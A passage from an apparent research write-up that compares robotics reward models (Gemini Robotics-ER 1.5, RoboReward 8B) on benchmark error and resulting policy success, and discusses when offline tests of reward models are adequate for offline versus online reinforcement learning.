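| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 50% | 80% |
| Human | – | 75% | 90% |

The reward model with the lower benchmark error produced the better policy on both tasks. With only two reward models, a benchmark with no predictive value would still have a 50% chance of ranking them correctly. RoboReward 8B also had the lower error on the natural failures from RoboArena, so we can't tell from this result whether the manufactured negatives improved the benchmark's predictions.

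The training method also affects how much reward errors matter. *Semi-supervised reward learning for offline reinforcement learning* used learned rewards to label about 8,000 recorded episodes for each of four simulated tasks, then trained policies only on those recordings. The policies were robust to imperfect rewards, although precision, the F-score and the area under the precision-recall curve still helped to choose between reward models. The training algorithm imitates recorded actions and gives more weight to the ones it estimates to be better, so a reward error changes the weights but gives the policy little chance to discover new behaviour that exploits the error. A policy that collects its own experience can discover such behaviour, so an offline test that is adequate for training on recordings may be too lenient for training that collects new experience.
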